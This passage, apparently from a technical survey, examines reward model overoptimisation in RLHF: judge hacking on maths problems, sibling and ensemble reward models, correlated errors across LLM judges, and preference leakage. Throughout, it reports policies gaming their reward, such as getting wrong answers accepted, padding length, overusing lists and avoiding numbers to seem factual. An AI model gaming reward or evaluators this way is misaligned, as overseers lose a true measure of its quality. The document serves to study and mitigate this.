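An experiment needs no gold model when a simple program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. A separate check of the final number gave the true accuracy. At the start, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

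The table shows results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 problems it hadn't trained on. The last row is a control in which the reward was the correct label.

| Source of reward | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 |
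| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.33 to 0.30 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.21 |
| Correct label | no judge | 0.33 to 0.32 |

Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.66. On the policy's training samples, this judge accepted 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% in steps 101 to 150. The accepted wrong answers were usually fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

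In the control, which used correct labels, the small policy didn't improve detectably. On a larger test of 500 problems, it gained 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.9). The training recipe may therefore explain why the policy didn't improve under the judges, but it doesn't explain the falls in accuracy, since accuracy held steady in the control. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points with correct labels (1.3 to 9.6), but it ended level with or below its starting accuracy under each of the five judges that Wang paired with it.

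These runs also lacked the early phase in which the true reward rises along with the proxy reward. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. A rising score from the reward model used in training therefore doesn't guarantee even a temporary improvement.

### Biases in the design

Most gold-model experiments use labels without noise, which probably makes overoptimisation look milder than it is. Dubois and colleagues compared three sources of labels. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on a simulated rater. The pattern also appeared with a pool of 13 simulated raters whose choices the researchers reversed 25% of the time. It disappeared when GPT-4 with a single prompt supplied consistent labels and also judged the results. Human choices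 differed from a majority vote 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found falls even with noise-free labels, so noise isn't the only cause. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the relation between data and peak gain kept its shape when noise changed a third of the labels.

The proxy also learns from the gold model's own labels, which are correct by definition. Human labels contain consistent mistakes, which a proxy trained on them also learns. The simulation leaves this error out, so the optimism it measures is too small. The gold score can rise and then fall even without a proxy trained on the gold model's labels. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) replaced the trained proxy with a formula that rewarded only response length. The score from a 34-billion-parameter gold model rose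 for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. A penalty for repetition made the fall smaller. When the formula also rewarded relevance to the prompt, the sharp fall disappeared.

Measured optimism is also too small when the gold model and the proxy come from the same pretrained family. The gold model is then like the sibling in the earlier Gaussian example, where only 40% of the proxy's optimism was measured. Using a gold model from another family reduces this bias but may not remove it. Wang and colleagues used two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, whose scores had a correlation of 0.925 on ordinary responses. Both belong to the same series of reward models, so some of that agreement may come from shared training data.

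Whether the proxy and the policy come from the same model family seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found that proxies overrated policies from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than other proxies did. Most of this difference existed before optimisation and it barely grew, so it largely cancels out when researchers measure gains over the starting policy.

The last omission is the difference between the gold model and people. The full optimism has two parts:

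proxy − people = (proxy − gold) + (gold − people)

Gold-model experiments measure how much the proxy overrates responses relative to the gold model, but not how much the gold model overrates them relative to people. The gold model probably does overrate responses after optimisation, because a proxy that learns from it also learns some of its mistakes, and the policy then exploits them. In the runs with reasoning judges, the gold model's overrating hid the failure completely. If this overrating is still growing when the gold model's score peaks, people's ratings have already begun to fall. Its size is unknown without human ratings of the optimised responses, and a particular gold model might even underrate them.

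Many of the proxies in these experiments were small, with as few as 3 million parameters in the original study and 70 million in the work on repeated rounds. Larger proxies overoptimise less, so the published curves probably exaggerate the losses that a reward model with billions of parameters would cause at the same KL divergence. The policies were also small, which may bias the results in the other direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its curves might break down once policies could manipulate their proxies, and by 2026 a policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to do so. It is unknown whether, on balance, these experiments overstate or understate the problem for current policies and reward models.

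## How independent is a second reward model as an evaluator?

Outside simulations, developers have no gold model. The easiest substitute is a second reward model that was not used to train the policy. The more errors it shares with the proxy, the less of the proxy's overestimation it reveals.

### Splitting the preference data in half

For the split-data test described earlier, Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half of their comparisons. They then trained policies of the same seven sizes, using models from the first half as proxies. In one experiment every policy used the 52-billion-parameter proxy, and in the other each policy used a proxy of its own size. All seven test models from the second half scored every policy during training.

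Bai and colleagues aligned the models' zero points by subtracting each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This doesn't align the spread of the scores, so the fairest comparisons are between models of the same size. In every run, the proxy and the test model gave similar scores at first, but the proxy's scores later became higher. In one plotted example, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Policies trained against small proxies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, and the researchers concluded that larger preference models are more robust.

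The early agreement is evidence that errors specific to one half of the labels weren't yet raising the policy's score much, but errors common to both halves could still have been raising it. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may have "correlated robustness failures".

They also describe a failure that training on either half of the data would probably produce. In a test dialogue written by people, the assistant has two possible answers to a question about US presidential elections. In the first, it admits that it doesn't know, and in the second, it claims to have searched the web and fluently explains that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes to win (the real number is 270). The preference models scored the second answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contained only responses generated by language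 models, which is true of both halves.

The same paper compares preference-model scores with human judgement, but for later policies whose preference model was trained on all the data. Crowdworkers talked to two snapshots of a policy at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, where a one-point difference in preference-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The preference model predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

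Much of the discrepancy arose because the two evaluations used different kinds of conversations. In the automatic evaluation, the policy added one reply to an existing conversation, while in the human test the snapshots wrote all the replies. The discrepancy shrank considerably when the preference model scored the crowdworkers' own conversations. A test model trained on the other half of the data would have missed this part of the error if it had scored the same existing conversations as the proxy.

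### Twenty-five reward models from the same labels

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the reward models trained on Anthropic's two halves of the data both started from networks pretrained on the same data, so the split may understate reward hacking. In their own experiment, they kept the labels the same and varied the network. The 25 reward models at the largest size, 3 billion parameters, were almost interchangeable by the usual test, accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% for helpfulness in dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

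The researchers then used each model to pick the best of n summaries and scored its choices with the other models. The table gives the average scores at the largest size. The last two columns give the share of the selecting model's apparent gain over n = 1 that is missing from the sibling's scores.

| n | Selecting model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed | Missing, same seed | Missing, different seed |
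|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | | |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 | 11% | 24% |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 | 11% | 24% |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 11% | 24% |

At n = 64, the score from the reward model used for selection rises by 2.208 points. The score rises by 1.958 points under another reward model with the same pretraining seed, and by 1.676 points under one with a different pretraining seed.

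The missing shares barely change with n. This matches the earlier Gaussian model of shared and private error, in which the missing share equals the private error's share of the score variance for any n. The model also predicts that two siblings will score the same summary higher in a random pair 85% of the time if private error makes up 11% of the variance, and 77% of the time if it makes up 24%. The observed rates were 86% and 78%.

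Two related reward models can give their highest scores to different summaries and still score each other's top summary highly. When two models with different pretraining seeds scored sets of 64 summaries, the same summary came first under both only 26% of the time.

The sibling reward models did not agree more closely at larger sizes. At 220 million parameters, the missing shares for best-of-64 summaries were 6% and 20%, both lower than at 3 billion. For best-of-32 dialogue responses at the largest size, the missing shares were 11% and 19%.

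Both 11% and 24% understate the proxy's true optimism, because even the siblings with different pretraining seeds learned from the same labels, with the same architecture and with text sampled from the same corpus. If the labellers overvalued long summaries, all 25 models could have learned to do so, and their scores would rise together. The 76% of the gain that remains when a different-seed sibling does the scoring is therefore a mixture of real improvement and shared error. The real improvement would be 56% of the apparent gain if shared error made up a fifth of the score variance, and 36% if it made up two-fifths. Comparisons among the 25 models can't distinguish these cases.

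Sibling reward models also agreed less as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Part of the drop may instead be because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and so harder to rank consistently.

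### An evaluator that never saw the labels

The main evaluator, a larger T5 model trained on the same labels, detected severe overoptimisation with small proxies. With a 220-million-parameter proxy for summarisation, the evaluator's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 as the researchers reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. With 3-billion-parameter proxies, its score for the summaries rose with every reduction, so it gave no sign of overoptimisation.

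The researchers then used a prompted PaLM 2, which had never seen the preference labels, to evaluate the policies trained with these largest proxies. To limit noise and position bias, they showed it each pair of responses in both orders and took a majority vote over eight samples per order. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluations did, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxy can overestimate a policy.

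That is the most likely explanation, but PaLM 2's preferences may also differ from people's. If it penalized long summaries more than people do, win rates would also fall as summaries grew longer. Eisenstein and colleagues relied on earlier research which found that the ratings of such judges correlate well with people's, but a correlation on other responses doesn't show which evaluator was closer to people on these.

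The comparison doesn't show whether shared labels or a shared network does more harm, because PaLM 2 differed from the proxies in both, as well as in size and method.

### What separate data can remove

Bastani and colleagues explain why a second model trained on separate data can repeat the first one's mistakes. An evaluation model gives the right average for an optimised policy if the policy is independent of the model and its data, and the model's predictions are unbiased for the choices the policy makes. Splitting the sample secures only the first condition.

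The argument carries over to reward models. Suppose a team could redraw its preference labels many times and train a new reward model on each set, always with the same network and labelling instructions. Write r̄(x, y) for the average score that a response would receive. For a test model trained on its own half of the data,

expected optimism = average of r̄(x, y) − t(x, y) over the policy's responses

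The proxy's score is r̄ plus an accidental error from its own half of the labels. A policy optimised against the proxy therefore moves towards responses where r̄ is too high, and the test model overrates those responses too. With more labels, the accidental errors shrink and the two halves' scores converge, but the error in r̄ may not shrink. A small gap between the halves can mean that both models are accurate, or only that the dataset is large.

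Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen in two constructed cases. In the first, the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a treatment's effect, the model is too simple to represent the truth. In the second, the model is flexible enough to represent the truth but can still fail.

In the second case, an agency assigns each refugee to one of two cities, A or B. Each refugee has a trait x, normally distributed with mean zero. The expected outcome is bx in either city, so no assignment is better than another. Nearly all the refugees in the historical data went to B, which makes it hard to tell whether x matters in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so it splits the effect evenly between these two possibilities, and the fitted model predicts bx in B but only bx/2 in A.

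This model predicts that refugees with a negative x would do better in A, where their disadvantage appears to be halved. Sending them there raises the predicted average outcome by b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20b, while the true average stays the same. A second ridge regression on separate data splits the effect almost the same way, so it predicts nearly the same false gain. Both models are very accurate on the historical data because so few refugees went to A.

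The proof assumes that the share of refugees in A shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. If that share stayed fixed and the penalty faded as data accumulated, the false gain would eventually vanish. The proof therefore shows only that sample splitting offers no general guarantee with finite data, even when the model can represent the truth. Many evaluations with split samples may still be roughly right. The assumption is fairly realistic for language models, because optimisation can make a policy produce responses that are rare in the preference data.

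The paper's larger simulation of refugee matching evaluated each policy with the model that had produced it, and then with models trained on bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the original training data. Bootstrapping removed none of the bias for one type of model (a penalised logistic regression), some for another and most for a third. The simulation didn't test disjoint samples, so the case against relying on them rests on the proofs.

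### Where shared errors come from

The pretrained network is one source of systematic error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama networks. They differed in how highly they ranked agency and communion, which correspond roughly to achievement and fellowship. In one experiment, the difference stabilised about a third of the way through training and did not close. More preference data overcame some of the biases, but a large gap remained between published Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Those models use a training method designed to preserve some of the original network's abilities, which may also have preserved its biases. A team that trains both reward models from the same pretrained network would build such a bias into both.

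A different reward model can still share some of the proxy's errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work to fix them. If a proxy and its evaluator both favour confident answers, a policy can raise both scores by sounding more confident.

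Language models in general tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

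More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. A team that replaces a weak outside judge with a strong one gets better judgements, but they may be less independent. The same trend could have contributed to Anthropic's results, since two large preference models can agree because they are accurate or because they share more of their errors.

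Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to scoring responses. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for models from different companies. Some of this must come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

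*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Here too, a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

On multiple-choice questions about law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared mistakes lower a majority vote's score, as would the presence of weaker models. Optimising a policy against one of these models would reward it for producing the same plausible mistakes.

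Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their measure doesn't show how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, among all pairs of answers with at least one wrong, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. This is closer to the practical risk for an evaluator, because a model that is rarely wrong when the proxy is wrong is useful even if the two give the same wrong answer in those few cases.

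The evidence so far concerns errors on ordinary questions, but Wang tested whether the errors that policies learn to exploit in one judge also fool another. Wrong answers from policies trained against the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, while those from policies trained against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it. An outside judge can catch a good deal of exploitation, but how much depends on which judge the policy learned to exploit.

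### Judges related to the training data

An evaluator can also be related to the policy through the model that generated the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the inflated scores that result. The paper distinguishes three cases: the judge and the model that generated the data are the same, one derives from the other, or they belong to the same family.

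In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each generated responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's responses. They then compared these students in pairs, with the pair's two teachers as judges. For each student, they calculated how far its win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the win rates the two judges gave it, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage over the two students. If the average win rate is 50%, a leakage score of 28.7% means a student wins 64% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 36% with the other.

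| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could still be biased despite the near-zero scores in the last row, because the leakage score registers only biases on which the two judges differ. If they have similar preferences, each may favour the other's student as much as its own, which would fit with both differing from Gemini. A team that trained on GPT-4o's responses and used Llama 3.3 as its outside judge would then see its results confirmed even if both judges overrated the policy for the same reasons.

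Leakage grew with the proportion of the training data that came from the related model, and the smallest students had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. The main experiment used supervised training, so the numbers may differ for reinforcement learning. It also had no human ratings, so it shows that each judge favors its related students relative to the other judge, but not how far either judge's ratings are from human ones.

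Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistake. It also underrated models stronger than the judge, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. An outside judge can therefore overrate a weak policy and underrate a strong one, apart from any effect of optimisation.

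### Outside judges in recent papers

Recent papers on RLHF often use another company's language model as the outside evaluator. Several of the 2026 papers discussed earlier used GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-4.1. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model to reduce its biases and optimised Qwen and Llama policies against both the original and the edited version. They used Claude Sonnet 5, which they call an independent evaluator, to rate the responses for quality, unnecessary length and sycophancy. Claude has a different developer from both the reward model and the policies, so it is not related to them in the most obvious ways.

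The separation is weaker in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026). The reward depends partly on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from Google's Gemma 3, and the evaluator is Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a Google model. To reduce position bias, the researchers had Gemini judge each pair of responses in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

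One baseline policy was trained directly on Gemma's scores, starting from a model already trained on demonstrations. In Gemini's evaluation, it won 73.8% of decided comparisons against the original model, while the demonstration-trained model had won 79.0% without any reinforcement learning. If Gemini shared most of Gemma's errors, its scores should have favored the policy trained on Gemma's scores, so Gemini evidently didn't reward everything that Gemma did. It may still have inflated the 73.8%, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

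The passages that introduce these two judges give no comparison with human ratings. When researchers do validate a judge, they usually test it on ordinary models. Li and colleagues, for example, report a 96.7% rank correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes on difficult prompts. This correlation is little evidence that Arena-Hard can accurately score a policy that has learned to exploit judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a policy that had fooled its gold judge also did very well on Arena-Hard.

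### Reading agreement and disagreement

Disagreement between a proxy and its sibling is more informative than agreement. Suppose the two reward models are about equally accurate, have the same spread of scores on ordinary responses, and score the same outputs. If the proxy shows a larger gain, the difference estimates how much of that gain comes from errors the sibling doesn't share. The difference is also a lower bound on how much the proxy overstates the true gain, provided that the error the two models share has not fallen during optimisation.

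If the first two conditions aren't met, a gap can be misleading, because a weak sibling may show a smaller gain when it misses real improvement. Anthropic's smaller test models, for instance, distinguished less sharply between better and worse policies than the larger ones.

A fall in the sibling model's score is a warning to stop training. But the sibling's score peaks too late if the error it shares with the training reward model is still growing, as a gold model's score would.

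In the earlier best-of-n example, the true gain was d(0.6 − 0.12d), where d was the square root of the KL divergence. That gain peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5. Suppose the shared error adds 0.2d to the sibling's score. The sibling's score then peaks later, at d = 3.33, where it shows a gain of 1.33 and the true gain is 0.67. Stopping there would keep 89% of the best achievable gain, so in this example the sibling is a fairly good guide to when to stop, but its score overstates the policy's true gain by a factor of two.

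Agreement between the two reward models supports a narrower conclusion, which depends on what they don't share. If they differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, agreement makes it unlikely that the gain comes from an accident of fine-tuning. If they were trained on disjoint halves of the data, it also makes it unlikely that the gain comes from chance in which labels were sampled. An evaluator with a different network, different labels and a different developer rules out more, but both models may still reward long, confident or well-formatted answers.

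Adding more reward models related in the same way would not resolve the doubt. Averaging their scores cancels the errors unique to each model, but the average still converges to the true reward plus all of the error they share.

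## What does an ensemble of seeds add?

The benefit of averaging the scores of several sibling reward models depends on whether the average is used to train the policy or to evaluate it. A policy trained against the average of five models has less model-specific error to exploit than one trained against a single model.

Averaging adds much less when the ensemble is used as an evaluator. In the earlier Gaussian example, best-of-64 with one proxy gives a true reward of 1.66, and a sibling scores the chosen responses at 2.65. An average of five siblings also gives 2.65, because each sibling took no part in the selection and its private errors already cancel over many prompts. Adding siblings protects against a badly trained one but doesn't bring the expected score closer to the true reward. If the proxy is one of the five, the average rises to 2.78.

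### Four ways to combine scores

Most experiments use one of four rules:

- **Mean:** the average of the members' scores.
- **Median:** the middle score.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus a spread penalty:** the average, less a multiple of the scores' variance or standard deviation.

Suppose one of five members overrates a response by 5 points and the other four score it correctly. The mean overrates the response by 1 point, while the median and the minimum are correct. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is 2, from the mean makes the score 1 point too low. If all five members overrate the response by 5 points, all four rules overrate it by 5. A drawback of the minimum is that a good response can get a low score if even one member underrates it.

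The members' scores must be on a common scale before these rules are applied. The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores don't affect which response has the highest mean, but they can distort the results of the other rules. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points below the others, taking the minimum is the same as using that member alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty to reward-model training, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pulls the average of the two scores towards zero without restricting the difference between them.

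An ensemble member whose scores vary twice as much as another's has twice the influence on the mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale each judge's scores using a separate set of responses. They note that a single correction per judge can still leave differences between judges on individual prompts, which then look like disagreement about quality.

### Ensembles against a gold model

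*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold model in place of human raters to test ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with different fine-tuning seeds. The seed determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

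With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance avoided overoptimisation in both cases, but taking the mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

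Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did eliminate it and barely lowered the gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

The choice of rule also mattered more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. With noisy labels and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, policies trained on the mean beat single-proxy policies on gold score in 56% of comparisons, and those trained with the variance penalty did so in 63%. Under best-of-n, the figures were 72% and 74%.

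Picking the single proxy with the lowest validation loss would not have given a team the same protection as the ensemble. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did. Going from three ensemble members to four noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

The design favours ensembles because the gold model's labels contain none of the consistent mistakes that human labellers make. Randomly reversing labels adds noise, but much of it evidently became error that differed between proxies, which an ensemble can reduce. All five proxies trained on the same reversed labels, yet their scores disagreed much more from the start than those of proxies trained on clean labels.

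### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles from the 25 reward models described earlier. Each ensemble had five members, which either had different pretraining seeds or shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for the output with the highest mean score among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. The evaluator is the larger T5 model trained on the same labels.

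| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

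An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds did about as well on summaries as a single 3-billion-parameter model, and slightly better on dialogue. The ensemble has more parameters in total and requires five pretraining runs, which few teams would pay for. Varying only the fine-tuning seed is much cheaper, but it gave about half the benefit or less on summaries.

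PaLM 2, which had no access to the preference labels, also judged the ensembles' choices better than those of single models on both tasks. In its judgments, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did significantly better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds on summaries, but not on the other task.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles helped most when the reward models were small and the KL penalty was weak. The next table shows the evaluator's average score for dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, again using the mean.

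| Weight of KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At the weakest penalty, the policies trained against single models collapsed, and the ensemble with different pretraining seeds scored 1.57 points higher. That comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage, because a team with a single model could have used a stronger penalty. The advantage shrinks to 0.32 points if each method uses its best setting in the table. The ensemble still overoptimised, but later, with its score falling from 1.75 to 1.22 at the last step. Scores for ensembles of the larger models did not fall like this under this evaluator.

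No rule was clearly better than the mean. In the last row of the table, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. Conservative rules did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where the labels were noisy and the ensemble members shared a pretrained network.

### Failures that every member shares

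Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' responses and found patterns that ensembles had not prevented. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses contained a list, and preferred responses were no more likely to contain one than rejected ones. Policies trained against the ensemble used lists in about half of their responses, as did policies trained against three of the five individual reward models.

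Summaries and the passages they copied from the original post both roughly doubled in length, although labellers had only slightly preferred longer summaries and longer copied passages. In a third task, summaries were rewarded for factual consistency with their source. Policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave fewer chances for error. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded this strategy, and ensembles brought little improvement.

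Members can agree on such responses because their training data don't show where a pattern stops. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and don't care about length beyond that, but nearly all the training responses are shorter than 200 words. Five reward models might each learn that 100 extra words are worth between 0.45 and 0.55 points. For a 600-word answer, they would add between 1.8 and 2.2 points for the last 400 words, which are worth nothing. The minimum still overrates the answer by 1.8 points, and the members differ by only 0.4.

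Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on earlier research on ensembles. Members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad responses, where the data don't settle which is which. Optimisation moves the policy away from that boundary, into regions where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How much averaging can remove

The Gaussian example shows how quickly the benefit runs out. With a variance of 0.6 for the shared error and 0.4 for each private error, the average of m members has an error variance of

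0.6 + 0.4/m

Five members reduce the total from 1 to 0.68, which is 80% of the reduction an unlimited number would bring. The table shows the results for best-of-64. The held-out sibling is another model of the same kind that is not in the ensemble.

| Members | Ensemble's score | Held-out sibling's score | True reward | Optimism | Share of optimism the sibling reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
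| 1 | 3.31 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.14 | 2.80 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.04 | 2.89 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 6% |
| No limit | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 0% |

With five members, the policy is better and its score is less inflated, but the remaining inflation is harder to detect. Optimism falls by about a quarter, from 1.66 to 1.23, while the gap between the ensemble and the held-out sibling falls by more than three quarters, from 0.66 to 0.14. Shared error makes up 88% (0.6/0.68) of the remaining error, and the sibling has it too. A team that saw the gap shrink after switching to an ensemble might wrongly conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

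These figures follow from assumed variances, but the formula can be tested against Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results. If p is the private error's share of a single member's score variance, averaging five members should multiply the gain measured by an outside evaluator by 1/√(1 − 0.8p). For the 3-billion-parameter summary models, p was about 11% between fine-tuning seeds and 24% between pretraining seeds. The formula therefore predicts that an ensemble would increase the gain by about 5% with fine-tuning seeds and 11% with pretraining seeds, a ratio of 2.3 before rounding. The evaluator's average score rose by 0.110 points with fine-tuning seeds and 0.246 with pretraining seeds, a ratio of 2.2. Across both tasks and all three model sizes, the predicted ratios range from 1.8 to 4.1 and the observed ratios from 1.7 to 4.8, with each observed ratio within 20% of its prediction.

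The test supports the formula's treatment of private error. It can't measure shared error, because the evaluator learned from the same labels. By the same formula, a sixth summary model with its own pretraining seed would measure a gain only about 6% smaller than the ensemble's apparent gain, compared with 24% smaller than a single model's.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves, more generally, that gains against a proxy carry over to the true reward if the proxy's scores are close to the true reward on the starting policy's responses. It also derives how fast averaging reward models from different training runs reduces the distance between the proxy and the true reward. More runs still don't reduce the error that all the runs share.

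### Panels of LLM judges

A panel of different language models ought to share less error than an ensemble of seeds. Researchers often express the benefit as an effective number of independent judges:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. In the Gaussian example ρ is 0.6, so five members are worth 1.47 independent ones, and no number of members can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.67.

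Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between nine models from seven families when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Groups of five were worth 1.96 on average. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

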